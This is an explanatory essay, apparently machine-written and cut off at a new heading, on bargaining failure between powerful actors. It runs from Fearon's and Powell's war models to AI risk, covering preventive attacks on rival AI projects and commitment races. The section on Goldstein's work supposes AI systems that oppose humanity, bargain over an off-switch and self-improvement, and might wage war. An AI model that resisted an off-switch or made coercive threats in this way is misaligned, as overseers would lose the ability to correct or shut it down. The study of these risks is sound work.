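# Bargaining failure between powerful actors, and why it matters to people who put preventing suffering first

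## What bargaining failure is, and the ideas needed to discuss it

Bargaining failure is an outcome that is much worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. A war can be a bargaining failure, and so can a lawsuit that costs both litigants more than the sum in dispute. When the parties are nuclear states, or AI systems with at least as much destructive power, the result could be human extinction, or suffering on a scale that some people consider worse than extinction.

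Torges's main example in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He argues that both governments shared some broad notion of human values and would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one because they struggled to reach a settlement. He adds that each would probably have preferred complete surrender to the war they were risking. Torges uses the example to challenge the hope that intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants, would be enough to prevent a similar disaster between AI systems. On this reading, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both fairly faithful agents of people who did not want to die, but this did not resolve the dispute between them.

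Most of this matches the historical record. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents at George Washington University, the worst moment came on the evening of Saturday 27 October. The missile bases were close to operational, air defences over Cuba had shot down an American U-2 plane, killing its pilot, and Kennedy was under growing pressure to order an air strike or an invasion. On 26 October Khrushchev had implied in a letter that an American pledge not to invade Cuba would satisfy him. In a second letter, on Saturday morning, he added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first terms in a formal letter and sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in secret that the Jupiters would also be removed.

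Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night is the best single piece of evidence for Torges's reading. It reports Robert Kennedy's warning that if the Americans bombed the bases, the Soviets would retaliate in Europe, and millions of Americans and Russians would die in the war that followed. Kennedy said his government wanted to avoid that, and he was sure the Soviet government did too. In commentary the archive publishes with the cable, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein call the admission remarkable, because a negotiator who predicts retaliation weakens his own threat to attack. They interpret it as a bid for cooperation. Kennedy was guessing at Soviet wishes, but Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, welcomed steps to keep the two sides' ships apart and so avoid "irreparable and fatal consequences".

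The obstacles to a deal were small compared with the stakes. Burr and Nuti recount in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that American officials themselves argued that the Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable, and that Polaris submarines could replace them. The problem was how the concession would look. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the greatest difficulty was public discussion of Turkey, because an announced withdrawal would split NATO. Only nine American officials knew of the deal at the time, and those still alive did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. Each side was also unsure how far the other would go. President Kennedy (1962) had opened the exchange, in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, by saying he worried that Moscow might misjudge American "will and determination".

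Torges's account needs some qualification. The crisis ended in a bargain, so it is an example of a near-failure. It is hard to say how near, because the historian Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, could not establish from the declassified papers what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had not backed down. The remark about surrender is also conjecture. Robert Kennedy's message was that the United States would get rid of the bases, by bombing them if necessary. This is evidence that the government was willing to risk war, but not that it preferred war to surrender or that it was ready to surrender.

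### A territory to divide

To introduce the terms, suppose two countries, A and B, dispute 100 square kilometres of land. The numbers come from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the classic article on why states fight even though fighting is costly, where two parties divide 100 dollars.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a party, all things considered. In this example, each square kilometre is worth 1 to whichever country holds it, so a country that holds 60 of them at peace has a payoff of 60. If the countries fight, each has an even chance of taking all 100 square kilometres, and the war reduces each country's payoff by 20 whether it wins or loses. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Each country's expected value from war is therefore 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30. This is its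 disagreement outcome, which is what it gets if the two reach no agreement, and neither country has a reason to accept less.

Both countries prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 30 to war, which in whole numbers means any split from 31–69 to 69–31. The set of settlements that every party prefers to conflict is the bargaining range, and Fearon shows that one exists under quite general conditions. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B. A prefers a share *x* to war if *x* > *p* − *a*. B receives the rest, and prefers it to war if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* < *p* + *b*. So the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, and its width is *a* + *b*, the total losses from the war. This formula assumes that the parties judge gambles by their expected value; if they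 dislike risk, the range is wider.

The more destructive a war would be, the more settlements both sides prefer to it. If the cost of war rises from 20 to 150 for each country, the expected value of war drops to −100. A country that handed over the entire territory would get 0, which is still better than fighting. Torges describes this situation when he talks of surrender in 1962. Greater destructive power therefore makes it harder to explain why two sides fail to reach any settlement.

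An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every division of the full 100 square kilometres is Pareto-efficient, 95–5 as much as 50–50, so the concept doesn't measure fairness or help the parties choose among deals. War is not Pareto-efficient, because the two expected payoffs add up to 60 and the other 40 is destroyed.

"Worse for every party", in the definition of bargaining failure, is best read as a comparison of what the parties can expect when they choose whether to fight. Before the war, both countries expect 30 from fighting, and both could have had 50 by settling. After the war, the victor has 80, which is more than any settlement in the range would have given it, and it may regret nothing. Fearon's reply is that the victor too would have been better off getting the same land without a war. That is true, but the loser would have had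 little reason to accept such a settlement.

The last term is equilibrium. In a (Nash) equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Suppose that A and B each announce, at the same moment, the share they insist on. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for; otherwise, they fight. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium. So are 60 and 40, since B would cause a war by asking for more and would get less land by asking for less. Demands of 75 and 75 are also an equilibrium, and they lead to war. To avoid war by changing its demand alone, a country would have to accept 25, which is less than the 30 it expects from fighting. Both could do much better by lowering their demands together, but being rational does not guarantee that they will find such a deal.

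### What does not count as bargaining failure

Some catastrophes between powerful actors are accidents that have nothing to do with the terms of an agreement. In October 1962, Soviet submarines near the American quarantine line carried nuclear torpedoes, and their crews had to cope with extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). On the night of 27 October, the captain of one of them, B-59, could have used a nuclear torpedo against American forces, according to the National Security Archive, which draws on the recollections of an eyewitness, Arkhipov. That might have started a war while the two leaders were agreeing to avoid one. Torges makes a similar exception for autonomous weapons, whose interactions might be catastrophic without any failed bargain. In practice, such accidents are hard to separate from bargaining failures, because the submarines were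 only there because of the standoff, and a longer dispute gives accidents more time to happen.

One-sided conquest is not bargaining failure either. Suppose A is so strong that it is certain to win a war against B, at a cost of 1. A expects 99 from war, and no agreement can improve on that by more than 1. War may ruin B completely, but bargaining failure has to leave *every* party much worse off, and A loses almost nothing by failing to bargain. Better negotiation would do little for B here, since A has so little to gain from it.

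Sometimes one side prefers conflict to any deal the other could accept. Suppose A's ruler would gain 45 from the war itself, in prestige or security of office. His expected payoff rises from 30 to 75, B still expects 30, and no division of 100 gives both of them what they expect from fighting. Fearon calls this deadlock and thinks students of war assume it far too readily. It requires a leader who likes fighting for its own sake, a compulsive gambler (he allows that Hitler may have been one), or stakes that cannot be split. Even indivisible stakes need not cause deadlock. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) takes up the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that parties who agree on the odds of a war can hold a lottery with the same odds. Without the ruler's extra 45, a coin toss for the whole territory is worth 50 to each country,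 against 30 for the war.

Fearon leaves out rulers who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, although he considers this case very important empirically. The case complicates the definition of bargaining failure, because a war may suit two rulers and be a disaster for both their populations. Whether such a war is a bargaining failure depends on whom one counts as the parties.

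When one party's gain is always the other's loss, the parties cannot miss a mutually better agreement, because none exists. Such situations seem to be rare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) consider games between two players with two options each. There are 144 such games if they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count doesn't show how common pure conflict is in real disputes, but Dafoe and colleagues believe it is relatively rare there too.

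### Where the concern comes from

Scholars of international relations were the first to study the problem. Fearon asked why wars recur even though they are costly, and he objected that the usual explanations left out what stopped the parties from reaching a settlement both would prefer. His answer, in brief, was that states hide what they know and cannot always commit to keeping their promises.

Clifton applied this literature to AI in a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published in January 2020. His subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He writes about "cooperation failures", which include bargaining failures but also coercion and arms races in which both sides would be better off disarmed. He argues that theories about states do not simply carry over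 to AI, partly because the losses from inefficient bargaining may grow massively with the actors' capabilities. He also expects machines to differ from governments in how well they can make credible commitments, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another. Some of these differences could help as well as hurt. People using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same way, so the danger does not depend on autonomous AI agents.

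Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a broader programme in December of the same year. They define problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, with examples ranging from changing lanes in traffic to avoiding nuclear war. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the agent that serves it, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between several principals whose preferences all count. Solving alignment could leave problems of cooperation unsolved. According to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which summarises their paper, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation for work on these problems.

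Torges drew on both texts in 2021 and made the strongest claim of the three. He calls catastrophic bargaining failure a "unique existential risk" of multipolar scenarios, where several actors hold comparable power. He grants that such scenarios carry other risks, so "unique" should not be read too literally. He argues that aligning each system with its own developer would not remove the risk of bargaining failure. Alignment would suffice, he thinks, only if the systems had identical goals and this was common knowledge among them, which he considers unlikely. He offers his models as illustrations, not robust conclusions, so the article argues that the risk is real but does not show that it is large.

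Torges writes that in the worst cases the result could be human extinction "or even worse outcomes". Three terms help distinguish these outcomes. An extinction risk is the risk that humanity, or all intelligent life from Earth, dies out. An existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that causes cosmically significant amounts of suffering. The risk of a war that killed everyone quickly would be an extinction risk and an existential risk, but perhaps not an s-risk.

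How worrying this is depends on three questions. Why would capable actors fail to reach any agreement when so many acceptable ones are available? When does such a failure lead to catastrophe, and would that catastrophe mainly involve death or suffering? And should people who put preventing suffering first give the problem more weight than others do, and favour different remedies?

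## Hidden information and broken promises as causes of conflict

Because war is destructive, both sides could do better by settling, and Fearon asks why rational leaders would fail to do so. Several familiar answers don't explain this. The lack of a world government leaves states free to fight, but it doesn't explain why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. Expecting to gain more from war than it will lose isn't reason enough for either side to fight, because a settlement could give each of them as much without the losses.

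A version of the territorial example with unequal parties shows how much room for agreement there normally is. A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost A 10 and B 15. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it accepts any share of at least 50. B expects 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25, so it lets A have up to 75. The bargaining range is therefore 50 to 75. If both sides know these numbers and A can make one final demand, A demands 75 and B accepts, so B's weakness reduces its share but does not lead to war.

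This result depends on both sides knowing the numbers and keeping to the deal. Fearon's two causes of war, hidden information and unreliable promises, each remove one of those conditions.

### When one side hides what it knows

Suppose A does not know whether a war would cost B 5, which would make B fairly willing to fight, or 35, which would make B anxious to avoid war. The low-cost B expects 40 − 5 = 35 from war and will accept any demand up to 65. The high-cost B expects only 5 and will accept any demand up to 95. The only demands worth considering for A are 65 and 95, because anything in between would lead the low-cost B to fight and would be less than the high-cost B would concede.

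| A's demand | If war would cost B 5 | If war would cost B 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 |
| 95 | B fights, A expects 50 | B accepts, A gets 95 |

Let *q* be the probability that A gives to the high-cost type. Demanding 95 is worth 95*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 + 45*q*, which is more than 65 whenever *q* is above one third. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, demanding 95 is worth 72.5, so A's best choice given what it knows is to make that demand and accept an even chance of war. But if B turns out to be the low-cost type, they fight a war that leaves them 15 worse off in total, although both would have preferred any settlement that gave A between 50 and 65.

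B could try telling A its cost. Suppose A asked for only 65 whenever B announced a cost of 5. The high-cost B would then make the same announcement and keep 35 instead of 5, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves more generally that if B can say anything without penalty and A doesn't choose at random among demands, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

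To convince A, B has to do something it would be unwilling to do if war would hurt it badly. States build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances or make public threats that would embarrass their leaders at home if they backed down. Steps that bring war closer are especially convincing, because a state that dreads war will avoid them. A government may therefore risk war just to show that it is willing to fight.

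German leaders faced this problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned their ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to say such things whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also concealed how firmly he backed Austria, so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this is why the British foreign secretary did not see until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

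The two sides can also disagree about who would win. If A and B were each certain of victory in the first example, A would expect 90 from war and B 85, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. In 1904 Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and was willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its army, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

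Fearon is less sure that secrets explain this second kind of case, and his doubts matter for the later discussion of AI. Two rational parties with the same information should agree on each side's odds of winning. If they disagree because of secrets, each should treat the other's stubbornness as a sign that the other is stronger than it looks. Yet he knows of no clear case of leaders revising their military estimates this way in a crisis, although they often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He infers that many disagreements about relative strength may come from the limits of people's reasoning rather than from secrets.

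### When one side cannot bind itself

Now suppose A and B know everything about each other. The prize is worth 100 now and 400 later, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it from then on. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but that probability will later fall to 0.2. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whenever the war happens. If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290. If it waits, it can get at most 100 from B today. Later, B will expect 0.8 × 400 − 10 = 310 from a war, so it will leave A no more than 90. Peace therefore gives A at most 100 + 90 = 190, so A attacks now.

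Both sides would do better under a binding deal than by fighting. B expects 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 from a war today. If B could bind itself to let A have 100 now and 200 later, A would get 300 and B 200, which is 10 more for each than they expect from a war. But A foresees that once B is strong, B could expect 310 from a war and would have only 200 if it kept its word. In Fearon's account, a declining state like A attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears that its rival will attack it later.

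Whether A and B can avoid war depends on how far and how fast power shifts, and on how much war would cost them. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, B could offer A just enough to prevent war, with 100 now and 190 later. If war cost each side more than 60, A would prefer to wait even if its chance of winning fell to 0.2.

Powell (2006) generalizes this in *War as a Commitment Problem*. If future gains are not discounted, fighting becomes unavoidable when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than the surplus from peace. In the example, the amount B could secure rises by 120, from 190 to 310. The surplus is only 20, which is what remains of the 500 after subtracting what each side expects from war now (500 − 290 − 190).

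Powell showed that the same mechanism explains two other cases that Fearon had treated separately. In one, attacking first gives an advantage. In the earlier example, with a single prize of 100 and costs of 10 and 15, A might have a 0.75 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.45 chance if B does. A would then need at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B would refrain only if A took no more than 60. Both sides would still prefer a settlement between 50 and 75 to a war in which neither struck first, but any settlement gives at least one of them a reason to attack by surprise. Fearon doubts that this temptation is often strong enough to cause a war alone. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

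In the other case, a concession itself makes the recipient stronger. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon notes that such stakes lead to war only under restrictive conditions. If the parties can hand over the disputed thing in small enough pieces, each concession shifts the balance of power only a little, and they can keep adjusting the terms.

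### Prizes that nobody can divide

A third explanation is that some prizes cannot be split. Fearon accepted this in principle but found it less convincing than the other two, because states can pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When France and Prussia quarrelled over which prince should take the Spanish throne, the candidates could in theory have taken turns, but the conventions of monarchy made that unthinkable.

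Powell argues that this third explanation is really the second one. A and B could draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, like the two countries that tossed a coin for the whole territory. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and a war would still be worth 25 to it, so it has a reason to ignore the result. Drawing lots would work if B could commit itself in advance, as a company can by agreeing to binding arbitration. Other scholars have written about sacred places and homelands that people refuse to share. This refusal may explain why bargaining over them is so bitter, but Powell's argument still applies, because there is a deal both sides would prefer to war if they could rely on each other to keep it.

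Powell also thinks the literature has relied too heavily on hidden information. Hidden information explains the start of a war better than its persistence, because after a few years of fighting each side knows a good deal about the other. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell also points to Britain's path to war in 1939. As Britain learned what Hitler wanted, it became more confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. If hidden information had been the whole problem, Britain would have become more willing to settle as it learned more. Hidden information still matters, and real conflicts often combine the two causes. In 1914, German leaders' worry about the growth of Russian power made them readier to gamble on what Russia would do.

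### War between people and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2024) applies both causes to conflict between humanity and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would gain so little from a bargain that the model would no longer apply, as with one-sided conquest.

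His argument about information begins with the difficulty of measuring what AI can do. Developers test their systems on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), but nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a score on a multiple-choice test. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from. They might fight mainly over data and networks, and biological weapons might be useless against software. Even the people who train these systems have little insight into how the systems will pursue their goals, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may behave unexpectedly elsewhere.

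This shows that the odds would be hard to estimate, but the bargaining range shrinks only if the two sides estimate them differently. Goldstein recognises this gap and replies that AI systems may analyse evidence in ways people don't, that many people will refuse to believe machines could defeat them, and that both sides will have reasons to bluff. Only bluffing fits Fearon's strict account of rational conflict. This isn't a serious objection, because Fearon himself suspects that faulty reasoning explains many disagreements about strength, but it does make the prediction depend on the psychology of people and of machines that do not exist yet.

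The argument about growing power is the better of the two. AI systems tend to improve as developers give them more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and systems that help design their successors could speed up this improvement. Humanity would then be in A's position, strong now but facing a future in which it is weak. Goldstein points out that gradual shifts leave rational parties room to bargain, so sudden jumps in ability are particularly dangerous. A fast shift also gives the declining side little time to find allies or seek a compromise.

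Some bargains would be about power itself. People might want a reliable off-switch, and an AI system that accepted one would give up much of its ability to resist later demands. The system might want freedom to improve itself, but granting it would make people weaker by comparison. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, which seems too pessimistic given Fearon's point about small concessions. If improvements could come in small steps that both sides could check, the two sides might renegotiate after each one. Goldstein's argument is more convincing for an off-switch, which is harder to divide.

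Goldstein adds that a war of this kind might be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities and civilians because each side had its own to protect, whereas AI systems may have neither. He models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but prefers total war if it expects the other to choose it. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two parties who can talk would fail to solve a pure coordination problem. Goldstein's case therefore depends on machines and people being so different that they could not find or recognise a common limit.

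### Would states attack a rival's AI project?

Governments could fight over AI well before any AI system is able to wage a war. A government that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead is in the same position as A when A's chance of winning is about to collapse.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their reasoning that a state is in danger whether its rival keeps or loses control of a superintelligent system. The state therefore has a reason to attack even if it trusts its rival's engineers. The methods range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically damaging the facilities. This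 kind of deterrence could in theory prevent the war in the worked example, because A does not have to rely on B's promises if the fear of sabotage stops B from ever becoming dominant.

This depends on sabotage remaining a limited act. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that it could escalate into military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left as a threat, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a state that concentrates its AI development to guard it against theft also makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. It cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This evidence is only suggestive, because players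 in a game do not have to live with the results.

Other researchers think preventive attack is much less likely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the published estimates, and Burdette and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that affect the danger. According to a passage from RAND's work quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the odds are highest if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit for whoever gets there first. Powell's account describes much the same conditions, a shift that is both large and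 fast. This creates a problem for anyone who advises governments, because officials who come to believe the boldest forecasts about AI may become more willing to attack.

The leading state's beliefs about its own intentions do little to make its promises credible. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. In the worked example, B would give up 110 by keeping its word, so only a penalty greater than that would make its promise believable. An overwhelming lead in AI might be worth so much that damage to a country's reputation would matter little by comparison, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Intentions also change, which Fearon's model leaves out. A government that sincerely promises restraint may lose office, or may come to want more once it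 has more power.

Even so, Patell and Guest think restraint may be more feasible than this suggests, because a rival would be unsure whether such a lead was possible and whether the United States would achieve and exploit it. Such doubt can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose A is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.6. If B later offers the best terms it would be willing to honour, waiting is worth 190 to A if its chance falls and 350 if it doesn't, while attacking now is worth 290. A will therefore wait if it thinks the probability of a fall is less than three in eight. The same reasoning gives some support to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes making the United States more resilient to whatever rivals do with AI. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has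 less reason to attack to prevent it.

Uncertainty can also make matters worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that planes and missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities, so rival governments may judge the balance of power differently. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its networks. The opponent could hardly prove the breach without giving the state a chance to repair it, the same difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

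Rendall and colleagues find reasons both to doubt and to fear that a race to superintelligence would lead to preventive war. Many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which Goldstein cites as a preventive attack, was much less risky. On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A race would also add to the existing danger over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

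Fearon doubts that the shift in power would be as large as many people fear. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. If he is right and governments know it, a country that falls behind in AI still has its deterrent, and the case for preventive war is much weaker. But a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail would have the same reason to strike as one that was right.

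This argument rests on a model, some historical comparisons and at least one game, which are not evidence that an attack is probable. The risk is plausibly low while the value of a lead remains speculative, but it could rise quickly if one country visibly pulled ahead.

### How much the model explains

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, though few states are. Powell describes how rival factions inside a country can cause an international war that a unified state would have avoided, because the factions cannot commit to dividing the domestic spoils. An "AI side" might be no more unified. Goldstein assumes his analysis applies equally to one powerful system, a swarm of identical copies or a union of different systems, but a group's promise is unreliable if some of its members can ignore it.

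Powell also identifies a cause of war that does not depend on shifting power. If deterring an enemy means paying for a large army indefinitely, a single war to remove the threat may be cheaper. The simple examples above leave out the cost of maintaining peace, so they can make peace look more attractive than it is.

The most obvious difficulty is that most disputes end without war, as Goldstein says, though he gives no figures. Governments always have secrets, and no world authority ever enforces their agreements, so neither fact can explain why one dispute turned violent when another did not. Fearon accepts this but answers that the details matter, such as how fast power is shifting and how much a war would cost.

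Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On his view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example with two types of B, whether A's demand for 95 leads to war depends on which type A faces, and an observer who knew only what A knew could not have predicted the result. We can therefore use the model to identify dangerous situations, such as a sudden and visible lead in AI, but not to predict how often they will end in violence. Hidden information and broken promises may also not be the only causes of war. Powell reports Fearon's suggestion that parties with no secrets may still fight if they coordinate badly, as when two countries each insist on 75 square kilometres out of 100. Powell considers this a weak explanation unless someone can show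 why they would not settle on something better.

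## Incompatible demands and rival ideas of fairness

Powell wanted someone to show why two countries that each insist on 75 square kilometres out of 100 would not settle on something better. Suppose the countries have no secrets from each other, power isn't shifting, and each can bind itself to its promises. They still have to pick one of the 39 whole-number splits in the bargaining range, and they want different ones. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, counts the failure to pick the same one as a separate cause of conflict, which he calls miscoordination. Rational agents can miscoordinate because each acts on what it expects the other to do, and those expectations can be wrong.

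The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses to swerve or to dare, meaning to keep going. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9.

Let *p* be the probability that a driver assigns to the other swerving. Her expected payoff is 5*p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 9, from daring and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from swerving. Daring is better when *p* is above 5/6. A driver who is 90% confident that the other will swerve expects 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving, so she dares. If the other driver is just as confident about her, he dares too, and both get −9. Both drivers reasoned soundly and knew each other's payoffs exactly, but each wrongly expected the other to swerve.

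The crash is not an equilibrium, because either driver would have swerved if she had known the other would dare. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and the drivers disagree about which is better. Fearon expects parties who can talk to solve a pure coordination problem, where they don't care which solution they reach. In Chicken, talking may not help, because each driver has a reason to announce that she will dare, whatever she intends.

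A worse crash gives each driver more reason to be careful. If a crash meant a loss of 99 for each of them, daring would be worthwhile only for a driver more than 98% sure that the other would swerve. But each driver also knows that the other has more to fear, which is a reason to be more confident that the other will swerve. We can't tell from the payoffs alone which effect is stronger.

### The race to commit

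If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, she can no longer swerve. The other driver must now choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for −9, so he swerves and she gets 5. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this advantage of committing early is general. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care who started the conflict. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. Among agents like this, whoever commits first can win large concessions, so each wants to commit as soon as possible. If two of them commit without knowing about each other's commitment, the result is disastrous, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

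The advantage of committing first depends on whether an agent commits before learning of the other's commitment, not on which commitment came earlier in time. If agents can predict each other by simulating each other's reasoning, the race to commit may begin before they have met, and an agent that stops to think about its rivals risks discovering a commitment that it would then give in to. Each agent would do better if all of them learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing while it still knows little.

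*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives a more concrete version. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they see that the demands conflict. In the first territorial example, where each country expects 30 from war, a country doesn't need much optimism to demand 60. Suppose A thinks B will demand either 40 or 60. If A demands 40, it gets 40 for certain. If A demands 60, it gets 60 if B demands 40, and 30 from war otherwise. Demanding 60 is better for A if it thinks the chance that B will demand 40 is more than one in three.

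Each system could make its demand conditional, insisting on 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough. A system known to back down when demands clash gives its rival a reason to demand more, so it may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. Clifton thinks that adding layers of conditions could reduce the risk. Two parties whose demands clash would try a second bargaining procedure, then a third if that one fails. He also argues that better ways of making commitments credible, or of disclosing secrets, cannot fully solve the problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others will commit to.

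In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers several objections. One is that a clever machine would surely avoid a bad outcome that even we can foresee. He answers that the race pushes agents to commit before they have become clever, at least about the things that matter here. Another is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people are bad at binding themselves, while an AI system might only have to alter its own code. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to it. AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputations. These are reasons to expect the human record to be a poor guide, but they don't show how often races would end badly, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem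 is a big one.

An agent could also resist pressure by refusing to look at its rival's commitments. A blindfolded driver can't see that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, so the other driver has much less reason to do it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, relied on a similar idea, that a superintelligence could avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. This left a more modest hope that, if both sides took part in the scheme, a small overlap between their demands need not escalate into disaster. Scaling back the claim seems right, because two blindfolded drivers can still collide.

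A more promising reply is to remove the gain from excessive demands. Clifton mentions a solution by Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness, which is to accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that nobody gains by making it. In the territorial dispute with the more destructive war, war is worth −100 to each country. Suppose B thinks an equal split is fair, but A demands 60. If B accepts with probability 15/16, A expects 60 × 15/16 − 100 × 1/16 = 50, the same as if it had asked for 50. B has to bind itself to this policy in advance, because once A has made the demand, giving in is worth 40 to B and the gamble is worth only 31.25.

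This works well against an opportunist, who has no reason to ask for 60, but less well if A sincerely thinks 60 is its due or committed to the demand before it knew B's policy. A will then keep demanding 60, and B's policy creates a one-in-sixteen chance of a catastrophic war. That chance grows as the two ideas of fairness get further apart.

### Two concerts and two standards

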